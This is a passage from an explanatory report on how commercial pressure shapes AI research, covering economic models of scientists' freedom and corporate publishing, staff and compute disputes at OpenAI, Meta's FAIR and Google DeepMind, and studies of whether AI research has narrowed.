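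The larger prize also makes companies more likely to hire scientists too early. At the eighth stage from the end, a company could now expect to make about $70,000, while the same stage would be worth about $103,000 in a university. The company would still try to hire the scientist, because it considers only its own return. Much of the hiring of AI professors could be too early in this sense, though it could equally be efficient. To tell which, we would need to know how far their research was from a product, which in AI can be a short distance. The Transformer, for example, was useful for translation almost immediately.

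The model doesn't include compute, but one can add it by letting the chance of success differ between a university and a company. Suppose a shortage of computers halves the university's chance at stage 1, from 50 to 25 percent. Its expected payoff falls from about $41,000 to a loss of about $30,000. The company would still expect to lose $12,500, so nobody does the research. If the company's own computers raised its chance to 60 percent, it would take on the stage, expecting a profit of $25,000 before paying for the computers. A large advantage in compute can therefore move early research into companies, but a university's lack of compute may end that research.

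Compute may also change what scientists want. A researcher who can run large experiments only at a company may be less bothered by taking instructions there, which amounts to a lower z. In the model, companies should take over earlier when z is lower.

Some companies, such as 3M and Google, also offer freedom by letting certain employees spend a day a week on their own research. Aghion and colleagues model this by assuming that a manager must work to learn enough about a project to direct it. The manager works harder at this when more money is at stake, so scientists have the most freedom when their work is far from a product.

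In the five-stage example, suppose supervision is just cheap enough that the manager always takes control at the last stage. If a company did stages 2 to 5, the chance of the manager taking control would be about 5 percent at stage 2, 16 percent at stage 3, 42 percent at stage 4 and 100 percent at stage 5. Pay would rise from about $105,000 to $200,000 over the same stages to make up for the lost freedom. A researcher who joined at stage 2 would find the company much like a university, and would later lose freedom because the research had gone well.

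The company can't credibly promise to leave scientists in control of their research, because it gains by taking control once it has hired them. A university can make that promise because its managers gain little from directing research and because professors have tenure. The scientists in the model foresee this and ask for a wage that accounts for it from the start. Real scientists may not foresee it. A company can then hire them cheaply at first, but may face resignations or demands for more money when it tightens control.

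### When rivals use the research

Aghion and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that rivals might copy a company's research, so their model can explain why scientists lose freedom at companies but not why companies keep research secret. Arora and colleagues did study copying, using data on 3,807 publicly traded American manufacturers from 1980 to 2015 and about 800,000 scientific papers by the firms' employees.

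Patents often cite scientific papers, and Arora and colleagues use these citations to measure who uses a company's research. When a company's patent cites one of its own papers, they count this as internal use. When another company's patent cites the paper, they count it as use by a rival, weighted by how much the two companies' products overlap, so a citation from a company in a different business counts for little. In a typical year, firms with cited papers received 8.6 citations from other companies, or 3.1 after this weighting.

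Arora and colleagues then compared each company with itself over time. A company published more when its own patents had been citing its research, especially its recent research, and less when rivals' patents had. But a scientific boom might raise both a company's publishing and its rivals' citations, which would hide some of the harm done by copying. To get around this, they used research tax credits. When a credit makes research cheaper for a company's rivals, those rivals patent more and cite more papers, for reasons unrelated to how promising the company's own science is.

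With this correction, the elasticity of publishing with respect to rivals' citations was −0.146, about twice the uncorrected figure of −0.076. This means a doubling of rivals' citations is associated with about 10 percent fewer papers. For an average company, one extra rival citation is associated with about 0.2 fewer papers a year, and one extra internal citation with about 0.3 more. Stock-market investors also valued a company more highly when it used its own science and less highly when rivals used it.

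Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved cause and effect, and the tax credits don't settle the matter. Rivals who do more research may launch better products and hurt a company even if they never read its papers, and the company might cut its research budget in response.

Companies' research is increasingly used by their rivals. In 1990, a company's patents were as likely to cite its own science as a rival's, but by 2015 they were twice as likely to cite a rival's, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). Arora and colleagues found that, over the whole period, the citation rate rose by about 350 percent for rivals' patents and 150 percent for companies' own patents, while companies' papers per dollar of sales fell by about 60 percent.

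The 2020 version of the study estimates that these changes in citations could explain up to 40 percent of the fall in publishing. That seems too high, because it comes from multiplying the percentage increases by the elasticities, which works only for small changes. A 350 percent rise multiplies rivals' citations by 4.5, and 4.5 to the power −0.146 is 0.80, which implies a 20 percent fall in publishing. Including the effect of internal use, calculated the same way, reduces the fall to about 13 percent. Copying by rivals may still matter, but on these estimates it explains only a small part of the decline.

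The study also uses papers as its measure of research, so a fall in publishing may again mean more secrecy rather than less research. If research is less profitable when rivals use it, companies that can keep their methods secret have a stronger reason to look for new ones. Premise 2 of the argument about AI would then partly offset premise 1, because companies might fund more discoveries even though outsiders would learn less from each one.

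### Publishing in 2017, withholding in 2025

When Google published the Transformer in 2017, it could use the method in its own products, and few of the paper's readers worked for companies that threatened its main business, advertising. Publishing also helped Google recruit academics, who at the time expected to be able to publish, and outsiders improved the method at no cost to the company. In Arora and colleagues' terms, internal use was high and product overlap with most readers was low.

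By 2025 several companies were selling chatbots that competed with Google's own, and some people were using them instead of its search engine. Publishing a new training method would have helped those companies directly, so it would have done much the same for Google's reputation as before but hurt its business far more. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers about generative AI fits this account well, because a late paper still helps with recruitment, while rivals learn the results six months later.

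Patents offer little protection for methods of training language models. Arora and colleagues note that corporate publishing has declined least in the life sciences, where patents are strongest. A drug company can publish a patented molecule and still stop others from selling it. A company that publishes a training method would struggle even to find out whether a rival was using it, since training happens on the rival's own computers.

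Selective secrecy will also tend to hide the most useful work, because the research that a company most wants to use is usually what its rivals want too. In the data on manufacturers, papers that a company's own patents cited received about 1.1 citations from other companies' patents, compared with 0.1 for papers they did not cite.

Some facts don't fit the explanation well. Companies' share of AI conference papers began to fall before ChatGPT, OpenAI held back GPT-2 before it had a language model to sell, and DeepSeek published its R1 method although its models compete with OpenAI's. A little-known company probably gains more from a famous paper than an established company does, which could explain DeepSeek's decision. But if we attribute every withheld paper to fear of rivals and every published one to a desire for reputation, no evidence could count against the explanation.

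If companies restrict publication because they fear rivals, they should restrict papers on training language models much more than papers on subjects where they have few competitors, such as weather forecasting or pure mathematics. If a lab cut both equally, caution about legal risk or a wish to save researchers' time would be a better explanation. A developer that publishes freely while it is behind should also become more secretive as it nears the lead. If one took the lead and kept publishing its best methods even as it saw rivals profit from them, fear of rivals would look much less important than it does now.

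The speed of copying provides another test of why a company keeps its methods secret. If rivals can work out an unpublished method within weeks, withholding the paper protects very little, and a company that cares only about profit should publish to attract recruits. If the company still kept such methods secret for a long time, that would suggest habit or a real concern about safety.

Stern's method could test whether allowing publication helps AI companies recruit. If researchers still care about publishing, labs that forbid it should have to offer the same person more than labs that allow it, after adjusting for differences in compute and the value of company shares. If the offers turned out equal, AI companies would have given up little by restricting publication, and it would be unclear why they had published so much before.

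## OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind under commercial pressure

Aghion and colleagues' model predicts that a company will leave scientists alone while their work is far from a product, and take control as the stakes rise. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research lab all attracted people who wanted to do open-ended research. All three companies now have a great deal of money at stake in language models, and each has moved people and compute towards them. The usual summary that products crowded out research fits Meta fairly well, OpenAI less well and DeepMind only in part.

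### Computing credits at OpenAI

In February 2026, ten current and former OpenAI employees told the Financial Times that the company was putting ChatGPT ahead of longer-term research. The Irish Times also ran the story, as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. OpenAI researchers have to apply to senior executives for computing "credits" to test their ideas. People close to the company said that executives had often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or had granted them too little compute to show whether an idea worked. One former senior employee said that these researchers felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets". OpenAI had also wound down some projects unrelated to language models over the previous year.

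A compute grant that is too small can do as much harm as a refusal. Suppose an established method has a loss of 3.0 × C^−0.05 and a new one has a loss of 3.1 × C^−0.06, where C is compute in multiples of a small test run. In the small test, the new method's loss is about 3 percent higher. The two methods are equal when C reaches (3.1/3.0)^100, or about 27, and at C = 1,000 the new method's loss is nearly 4 percent lower. A researcher with credits for only the small test would have to report a failure. But most methods that do badly in a small test are probably bad, and no company can afford to test all of them with 27 times the compute.

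Competition made executives less willing to take risks. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had just beaten OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code. The code red can't explain everything the employees described, though, because some of the projects had closed earlier in the year.

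The teams behind Sora and DALL-E, which generate video and images, also felt short of resources. Both were products, so OpenAI was choosing language models over everything else, rather than simply products over research. Work on language models also includes a good deal of fundamental research, such as the training method behind o1. Even one of the people who complained about the lack of room for original research said OpenAI was getting "really big gains" from scaling up compute, algorithms and data.

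Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the employees' account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took most of the company's compute and investment and included hundreds of bottom-up projects. Both accounts could be true, because the employees were complaining about exploratory research, while Chen's category presumably includes long-term work on language models. For example, if OpenAI spent 60 percent of its compute on long-term research and 57 of those 60 points went to language models, Chen would be right, but all other long-term research would share 3 percent. If 300 projects split that 3 percent equally, each would get 0.01 percent of the company's compute.

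### Jerry Tworek's dispute

Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 after nearly seven years. He had led the reasoning models team and belonged to the core group behind o1 and its successor o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He told his team that he was leaving to try kinds of research that were difficult to pursue inside the company. He had continual learning in mind, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows.

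People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders had rejected his requests for more staff and compute, which led to a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. People familiar with the dispute said OpenAI refused because Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular scientific approach and thought the company's existing language-model architecture was more promising. If that was the only reason, a research institute with no customers might also have refused.

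Commercial pressure and scientific judgement are hard to separate here. Chips used for a speculative project can't improve the model that customers are comparing with Gemini that month, so a chief scientist facing strong competition may demand more evidence before backing an unusual idea. It would help to know whether OpenAI funded other approaches to continual learning. If it did, the disagreement about Tworek's approach was probably the deciding factor, but if it turned them all down, pressure to improve ChatGPT becomes a more likely explanation. Tworek's career shows that OpenAI does back ambitious new methods, at least when they improve language models.

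The Financial Times named two other people who had left over the change in strategy, but neither was looking for new methods. Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy, joined Anthropic. Two people said she had faced an "impossible" task in protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham's complaint, described in the account of OpenAI's economic research, was about publishing bad news. The case that OpenAI deprived exploratory research of resources therefore rests on Tworek's departure and on anonymous sources.

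### How Meta's research lab lost Llama

Mark Zuckerberg and LeCun founded the Fundamental AI Research lab, or FAIR, in December 2013. Goldman (2025) interviewed seven former Meta employees about the lab's history for *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*. One researcher who left in 2021 recalled that people could pitch a project in robotics, computer vision or speech recognition to a manager "and just do it". William Falcon, who did some of his doctoral research there in 2019, compared it to being a professor with much more compute and much better pay. The benefits to Meta included software that tags friends in photographs.

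FAIR's difficulties began before ChatGPT. In 2022 Meta moved the lab into Reality Labs, its division for virtual and augmented reality, and many researchers left. FAIR regained its standing in 2023 by building Llama and Llama 2, but more than half of the first Llama paper's 14 authors were gone within six months. Many of the people who had worked on Llama left after a fight over compute with another research team at Meta, whose rival model the company eventually abandoned. Product work therefore doesn't explain all of the lab's departures that year.

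After the second version of Llama, Meta gave the project to a product group called GenAI. In January 2024 the company combined FAIR and GenAI into a single organisation, which one former FAIR leader called a "blow". Former employees told Goldman that Meta had steadily moved resources from open-ended research to products, and that FAIR had less compute than the generative AI teams. Meta would neither confirm nor deny this, because it does not comment on how it allocates compute.

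GenAI released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, a few days after Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, announced that she was leaving. An experimental version briefly ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two unnamed models. Meta confirmed that it had customised that version for chat. The public models did far worse, and by October they ranked in the 80s and 90s for general text (Buntz, 2025, *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers*). FAIR had mostly not been involved, so Llama 4's weak reception was a failure of the product organisation and is not evidence that Meta had spent too much on exploratory research.

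LeCun, who took charge of FAIR temporarily, insisted that it was not dying. He called the change "more like a new beginning" and argued that a separate product group left the lab free to pursue long-term goals. This was reasonable, since researchers who don't have to ship the next Llama have more time for long-term work. But it depended on Meta continuing to give FAIR compute and letting it choose its own problems.

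### The superintelligence group and the October cuts

In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than people. Fortune (2025) pointed out that FAIR had never claimed to pursue it. LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, now reported to Wang (Smith, 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*).

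Wang split the division into four units. He led TBD Lab, which trains large language models, and told FAIR to feed its work more directly into models, BTW Media reported. Under this report's definitions, FAIR could still do fundamental research, because a general method for training language models would count, but it would have much less room for exploratory research.

On 22 October, Wang announced roughly 600 job cuts across FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams. TBD Lab had no cuts and kept hiring. Wang wrote in a memo that a smaller team would need "fewer conversations" to make a decision. The cuts removed about one in six of the division's employees, leaving just under 3,000. Buntz reports that insiders had told CNBC the division was bloated and that FAIR and the product teams were competing for compute. Since product teams lost jobs too, Meta was concentrating its effort on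 one model-building group rather than moving everyone from research to products.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025. He had long argued that language models would never reason and plan as well as people, and he wanted to work on "world models", which learn from video and spatial data how the world behaves. He had said these might take about a decade to mature. Meta's investors were already impatient. The company lost more than $240 billion in market value after Zuckerberg revealed plans to spend over $100 billion on AI in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. As in Tworek's case, LeCun disagreed with his employer about the science, and the research he favored would have taken longer to make money.

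FAIR still existed in mid-2026. LabIndex, an online directory of AI labs, listed its director as Rob Fergus, a co-founder of the lab who had returned from Google DeepMind in May 2025. Its present size is unclear. FAIR had about 1,000 employees in April 2025, and about 400 would have remained if all the October cuts had fallen on it. Other teams shared the cuts, so the number left was presumably higher, though resignations and transfers would have reduced it. FAIR is now a research unit inside a division that exists to build models. Its founder has left, and it no longer builds the company's main models but has been told to help the people who do.

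Meta's models have meanwhile improved. Superintelligence Labs released its first, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept it proprietary. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that by September Meta had launched a family of open models and an assistant under the Muse name. Tulloch, who had turned down Meta's enormous offer in 2025 but later joined the company, put off leaving until the launch had succeeded. Superintelligence Labs has also kept hiring well-known researchers, including Luke Metz from OpenAI in August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026).

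This recovery shows that a company can shrink its exploratory lab and still catch up within a year or so. It is unclear whether shrinking the lab helped, because Meta was also spending enormous sums on chips and new staff. It is also too early to tell what Meta lost, because the discoveries FAIR would have made might not have mattered to a product until the 2030s.

### The AlphaFold team at Google DeepMind

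After ChatGPT appeared, Google merged its two AI research labs, DeepMind and Google Brain, into Google DeepMind. The merged unit focuses more on the Gemini models than either lab had on any product. In June 2025 its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also became Google's chief AI architect, with a direct line to chief executive Sundar Pichai and instructions to get models into products faster (Chawla, 2025, *Google welcomes Koray Kavukcuoglu as Chief AI Architect*). One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

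The AlphaFold team became the best-known example. On 29 July 2026, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the group, whose work on protein structure had won John Jumper and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The newspaper had analysed the AlphaFold authors' job moves and spoken to people familiar with the moves, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

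DeepMind confirmed that it had reassigned most of the AlphaFold authors over the previous year. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that some went to projects based on Gemini, while others went to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Much of the team was therefore still doing science. Jumper and Jonas Adler had moved to "Code Strike", a group set up to make Google's AI better at programming. They and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, have since left for Anthropic.

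Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind staff who co-wrote the AlphaFold papers had left the company. Zeki's figure is 45 percent, or 13 of the 29 named authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper. The two counts cover different sets of authors, and Zeki may also have counted people who moved to Isomorphic as having left DeepMind.

Several outside scientists saw nothing wrong with ending the project. John Moult of the University of Maryland, who co-founded the contest in which AlphaFold proved itself, called DeepMind's decision "not surprising" because the team had done what it set out to do. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard, said she would have done the same. Both spoke to Scientific American for *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, which also reports a DeepMind spokesperson saying that many of the moves were more than a year old. Moult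 said related problems remain open, such as predicting how a protein changes shape as it works. But other groups are pursuing them, partly because DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's weights for academic use.

A finished project is a weak example of product work displacing research, so what DeepMind started next is a better test. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science programme, told the Financial Times that for nine years DeepMind had organised its science around "grand challenges" with concrete goals, and that this strategy "has evolved". The lab still works on particular problems, but it is also building Gemini-based systems that help scientists in many fields and may eventually automate parts of their work. A Chinese account, 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), reports that DeepMind told the newspaper the staff moves reflected its changing scientific priorities.

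Google can fairly describe this as broader science, since a general assistant could help far more researchers than a protein model. But it is also narrower, because a lab that approaches most problems through Gemini will have fewer reasons to invent specialized architectures like the one AlphaFold needed for proteins. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, reports a sense that science matters less to DeepMind than it did just before ChatGPT, but notes that the lab still has a large team working on it.

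Zeki's data on specialities show that DeepMind gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science over the past year, which does not fit the simple story that the lab is trading scientists for language-model engineers. Specialists in language models and multimodal systems, which also handle images or sound, made up 19.2 percent of the people who left and 15.6 percent of those who joined. Nolan describes this as a net loss, but it is a loss of share. About two people joined for each one who left, so about 31 such specialists arrived for every 19 who went. These figures describe people's expertise rather than their current work, however, and someone trained as a biologist may be working on Gemini.

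### Google's change of leadership

On 5 August 2026, Google announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu took over running DeepMind, reporting to Pichai. He now oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, according to the memos Pichai and Hassabis published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The same executive is therefore responsible for both long-term research and an app that had more than 950 million monthly users.

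Three DeepMind engineers told Beatrice Nolan that the change moved power from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Peers argued in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the change meant little, because Kavukcuoglu already ran the lab day to day. Hassabis's memo supports this, since he wrote in it that Gemini had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while".

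Google did not blame Hassabis for delays to its models, but Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June release date and was still unreleased in early August. Three engineers blamed Google's failure to prioritize coding in 2025. One of them said the company was preoccupied at the time with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Their complaint differs from the usual one about product pressure because they thought Google's existing business had led it to concentrate on the wrong capability, and they did not say it should have done more open-ended research.

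Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription company, suggesting that Hassabis cared more about fundamental directions such as world models than about coding, which mattered more to competition at the time. Shipper is an outsider guessing at Hassabis's motives. If Shipper is right, the person at Google most inclined to defend that fundamental work now advises on research but no longer runs the lab that does it.

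### How the three cases differ

| | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What shrank | Work outside language models, including images and video | FAIR, with some product and infrastructure teams | The dedicated AlphaFold team |
| What grew | Language models for ChatGPT | The group training Meta's next models | Gemini, coding and general tools for science |
| Who decided | Executives who grant credits; Pachocki opposed Tworek's approach | Zuckerberg and Wang | DeepMind's managers, then Pichai and Hassabis on the leadership |
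| The company's answer | Long-term research takes most of the compute | FAIR would go on pursuing long-term goals (April 2025) | Its scientific strategy has evolved |

Some of the executives who made these decisions were scientists themselves, including Pachocki and Kavukcuoglu, who started DeepMind's deep-learning team. DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team while Hassabis, who had shared a Nobel Prize for its work, was still chief executive. Meta comes closest to a case of businesspeople overruling scientists, since Zuckerberg put a famous research lab under an executive from a data-labelling company.

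Much of the evidence about motives comes from people who lost an argument or left. Goldman's seven sources on Meta were all former employees. The Financial Times spoke to both current and former OpenAI staff, and Nolan's sources at DeepMind were mostly still working there, but researchers who are satisfied with their share of the chips have less reason to talk to journalists. A researcher whose project got no compute may also sincerely overrate it. The companies also have reason to play down such complaints, because they need to recruit researchers and reassure investors.

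Still, not all the former employees criticized the focus on products, though they may have had grievances. Erik Meijer, whose team at Meta lost their jobs in 2022, thought it would be "great if FAIR disappears". He thought company labs should work closely with product teams, and companies that want fundamental research should give universities money with no conditions. Another former FAIR researcher saw the focus on products as part of a cycle and expected exploration to return "very soon".

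The case about Meta depends least on such witnesses. Wang's memo, the job cuts and FAIR's new instructions show that Meta reduced the lab and tied it more closely to its models. DeepMind likewise confirmed the AlphaFold moves, and only their meaning is in dispute. The central claim about OpenAI concerns compute, which outsiders can't observe, and the employees didn't say how often the company refused requests. Every lab with limited chips turns down some requests, so judging the claim would require knowing whether OpenAI refused exploratory projects more often in 2025 than in 2023, and how much compute the approved ones received.

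## Does product work narrow the search for new methods?

Moving researchers to language models slows fundamental progress only if they would otherwise have found a better method. François Chollet, then a Google engineer, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by "probably like 5-10 years". Chollet defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than by how many it already has.

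Chollet blamed OpenAI for ending open publication of frontier research and for setting off a burst of excitement about language models that attracted nearly all the new money and people. He called language models "an off-ramp on the path to AGI".

Secrecy is a separate problem from concentration on the same methods. Labs could all build language models even if they published everything, and they could try very different methods without publishing any of their work. Secrecy may even reduce concentration, because labs that can't copy each other are less likely to end up using the same methods.

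The harm from concentrating research on language models depends on whether Chollet was right that they are a dead end. If he was, much of that work was lost time, but if AGI turns out to be a greatly improved language model, the work brought it closer. Chollet did not explain how he estimated a delay of five to ten years, so the figure is a guess.

### Similar complaints

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that scaling, which means training larger models on more data, had "sucked out all the air in the room", almost the same image Chollet used. He said this had left more companies than ideas. Companies love scaling, he said, because it is a low-risk investment. More data and compute reliably give a better model, while researchers told to discover something may find nothing. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age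 of scaling, but expected research to matter more again because the supply of training text is finite.

Soon after leaving OpenAI, Jerry Tworek said in an interview that it made him "extremely, extremely sad" that all the labs were trying to do the same thing (summarised in Stellar Moments, *Jerry Tworek*, 2026). Each has to ship the best model every quarter, so it takes fewer risks. Large labs also divide research among teams with fixed boundaries, and an idea that falls between two teams may have no one to work on it. Tworek thinks high pay further discourages risk, because researchers with more to lose choose safer projects.

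In advice on running a research lab, quoted in New Savanna's *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation* (2024), Yann LeCun wrote that "6-months milestones never bring breakthroughs" and that managers should hide promising rogue projects from their superiors. Llion Jones, who co-invented the Transformer and co-founded the Tokyo company Sakana AI, told a TED AI audience in October 2025 that he was sick of Transformers and that record amounts of money and talent had somehow narrowed research.

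These people know the labs well, but they also have a stake in the matter. Sutskever and Jones were running companies that pursue other approaches, and Tworek planned to work on new architectures. LeCun was still at Meta when he gave his advice, but he had long argued for an alternative to language models.

### Exploration and exploitation

The problem is usually described in terms of exploitation and exploration, after a 1991 paper by James March, who studied how organisations learn. Exploitation means doing what looks best given present knowledge, and exploration means trying things that might turn out better. March argued that organisations tend to explore too little because the rewards of exploitation are more certain, arrive sooner and are easier to trace to the people responsible. They risk falling into a competency trap, which *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes as growing ever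 more efficient at a practice that isn't the best one.

March also simulated an organisation whose members learn from its shared beliefs, while the shared beliefs improve by drawing on the best-informed members. When members adopted the shared beliefs quickly, everyone soon agreed and learning stopped, even though some of the beliefs were wrong. Slow learners helped by holding unusual beliefs long enough for the organisation to adopt the correct ones.

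Some exploration is worthwhile even when the alternative looks worse. The standard illustration is a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. One well-known rule, UCB, gives each machine a score and plays the machine with the highest:

score = average success so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of plays and n is the number on that machine. Suppose that after 100 plays the first machine has paid out on 60 percent of 90 tries and the second on 40 percent of 10. Their scores are about 0.92 and 1.36, so the gambler should try the second machine again, because ten tries say little about it. A gambler with only one play left should choose the first.

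*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) makes the point about hiring software that a group whose members all follow one method can still explore a great deal if the method itself includes exploration. This also applies to AI labs, so the fact that every lab builds Transformers doesn't show how much each one spends on testing alternatives.

### Why companies might explore too little

The argument for underinvestment is that competition makes companies care more about the near future, so they put less into alternatives to the dominant method than would be best for the field. Work on the dominant method brings quick and visible gains, while exploratory work produces results late, if at all.

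Here are two invented projects that cost the same.

| | Improve the current method | Try a new method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff if it works | $100 million after 1 year | $2 billion after 8 years |
| Chance that it works | 80% | 10% |
| Value today, discounted at 10% a year | $73 million | $93 million |
| Value today, discounted at 25% a year | $64 million | $34 million |

A company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year should try the new method. If it also faces a 12 percent chance each year of dropping out of the competition, its effective discount rate is 25 percent, and it should improve the current method instead. A company can therefore favor the current method even if nobody there is short-sighted.

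The whole field explores too little only if others also fail to fund what the company drops. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) reviews economists' reasons why this might happen. In one model, researchers prefer to contribute to the dominant technology even when society would gain from continued work on a second one. In another, firms compete on the research that pays soonest and neglect research with larger long-term benefits. Whoever keeps developing an alternative also captures only part of the benefit, since others can combine it with their own work. For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with an older technique, tree search.

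### What if the dominant method deserves the money?

Concentrating on language models is a mistake only if the alternatives are good enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that the compute used for training had grown about fourfold a year for 14 years, and that no alternative, even a young one, seemed close to competing with the current approach. Language models have also improved a great deal since Chollet called them an off-ramp. If they keep improving, the labs may have been right to concentrate almost entirely on them.

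But the same DeepMind paper argues that success will probably weaken the incentive to fund alternatives, because they are riskier and take longer. Promising alternatives could be scarce because the alternatives are bad or because nobody has paid to develop them. Neural networks themselves were a minority interest for decades before faster computers made them useful. A survey in 2005 of mature competitors to the leading methods would probably have missed them.

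Exploration can also produce results early. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, needed two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64. On this view, a little compute can be enough to show that an idea is good. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that the Transformer became standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. So exploration often starts with small experiments and later requires much larger ones, which a company with a large product can best afford.

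Competition can also reward a company for being different. When every lab uses the same method, a lab that finds a better one gains a lead that its rivals can't close by buying chips. OpenAI's reasoning models are the best example. According to Stellar Moments, most people were focused on larger models when a few researchers at OpenAI came to believe that applying reinforcement learning to a language model would give it new abilities. OpenAI announced the result, o1, almost two years after it launched ChatGPT.

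Earlier work on the dominant method helped o1 succeed. Tworek said that reinforcement learning in games had produced narrow systems because those systems started without knowledge of the world, whereas a language model already had it. Products also bring in revenue to pay for experiments, and show developers which problems their models can't solve. Work on existing methods can therefore make the search for new ones more productive, as well as crowd it out.

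OpenAI's reasoning models are still language models, so o1 does not show that a company would fund a method that might replace language models. Even Tworek later found exploratory work hard to do at OpenAI. One success is also weak evidence of how many equally good proposals the labs turned down.

### Measuring the diversity of AI research

Klinger and colleagues tried to determine whether AI research had become narrower. They selected the AI papers from 1.84 million arXiv preprints and sorted them into several hundred topics, using software that groups words found in the same abstracts. They then calculated three kinds of diversity.

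| Measure | High when |
| --- | --- |
| Balance | Papers are spread evenly over topics |
| Weitzman | The topics differ greatly, however few papers some have |
| Rao-Stirling | Papers are spread evenly over topics that differ greatly |

The Rao-Stirling measure multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them, and adds up the results:

diversity = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ.

The distance d between two topics is small if they often occur in the same papers. Suppose a field divides its papers equally between two topics at a distance of 0.4. The field's diversity is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, where the 2 counts the pair in both directions. At a distance of 0.8, the diversity would be 0.4, but it would fall to 0.14 if 90 percent of the papers were about one topic.

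The balance and Rao-Stirling measures of diversity in AI research rose greatly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. The Weitzman measure rose earlier and more smoothly. Up to August 2020, when the data end, "narrowing" mostly meant that diversity had stopped growing, although some robustness checks showed a decline.

Klinger and colleagues repeatedly sampled 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without, all published after 2015, and the company samples were less diverse on every measure. Companies specialised in language, vision, recommendation systems and computing hardware, while universities did more work on health, law and ethics.

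The difference is less clear between individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, adjusting for how many papers each had published. Companies were less diverse in eight of the nine versions of this comparison that allow a straightforward test of company status, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also leading universities such as Stanford, MIT and Berkeley. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that narrowness may come from being near the frontier as much as from having a product.

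Topic diversity is also an imperfect measure of exploration. A paper that applies a standard neural network to brain scans increases topic diversity without trying a new method, whereas a paper that introduces a radical new way of training language models would count as one more paper on language.

In a sample of papers that came with code, Houssard found that teams with both academic and company authors leaned towards the companies' questions and practices, and that these teams' papers and code were more successful. Companies may therefore narrow the field partly by example, since academics who want citations have reason to work on the same questions.

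### The years since ChatGPT

More recent studies confirm that attention has become concentrated, but in their data the change began well before ChatGPT. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed 2.5 million papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. They scored random pairs of papers from 0, if the two used the same terms in the same proportions, to 1, if they shared none. The average score stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell almost in a straight line, and the fall even slowed a little after 2021.

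Some of that fall in diversity may have little to do with topics. Bekkerman and colleagues found that boilerplate explained much of an apparent loss of diversity in biomedical papers, but they filtered out boilerplate only for those papers. Computer science papers also became more alike in format over the same years. But the terms that had become common in them pointed to a real cause, the growth of deep learning and generative AI.

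Lu, Bao and colleagues studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 for *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026). They picked the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient had been flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced.

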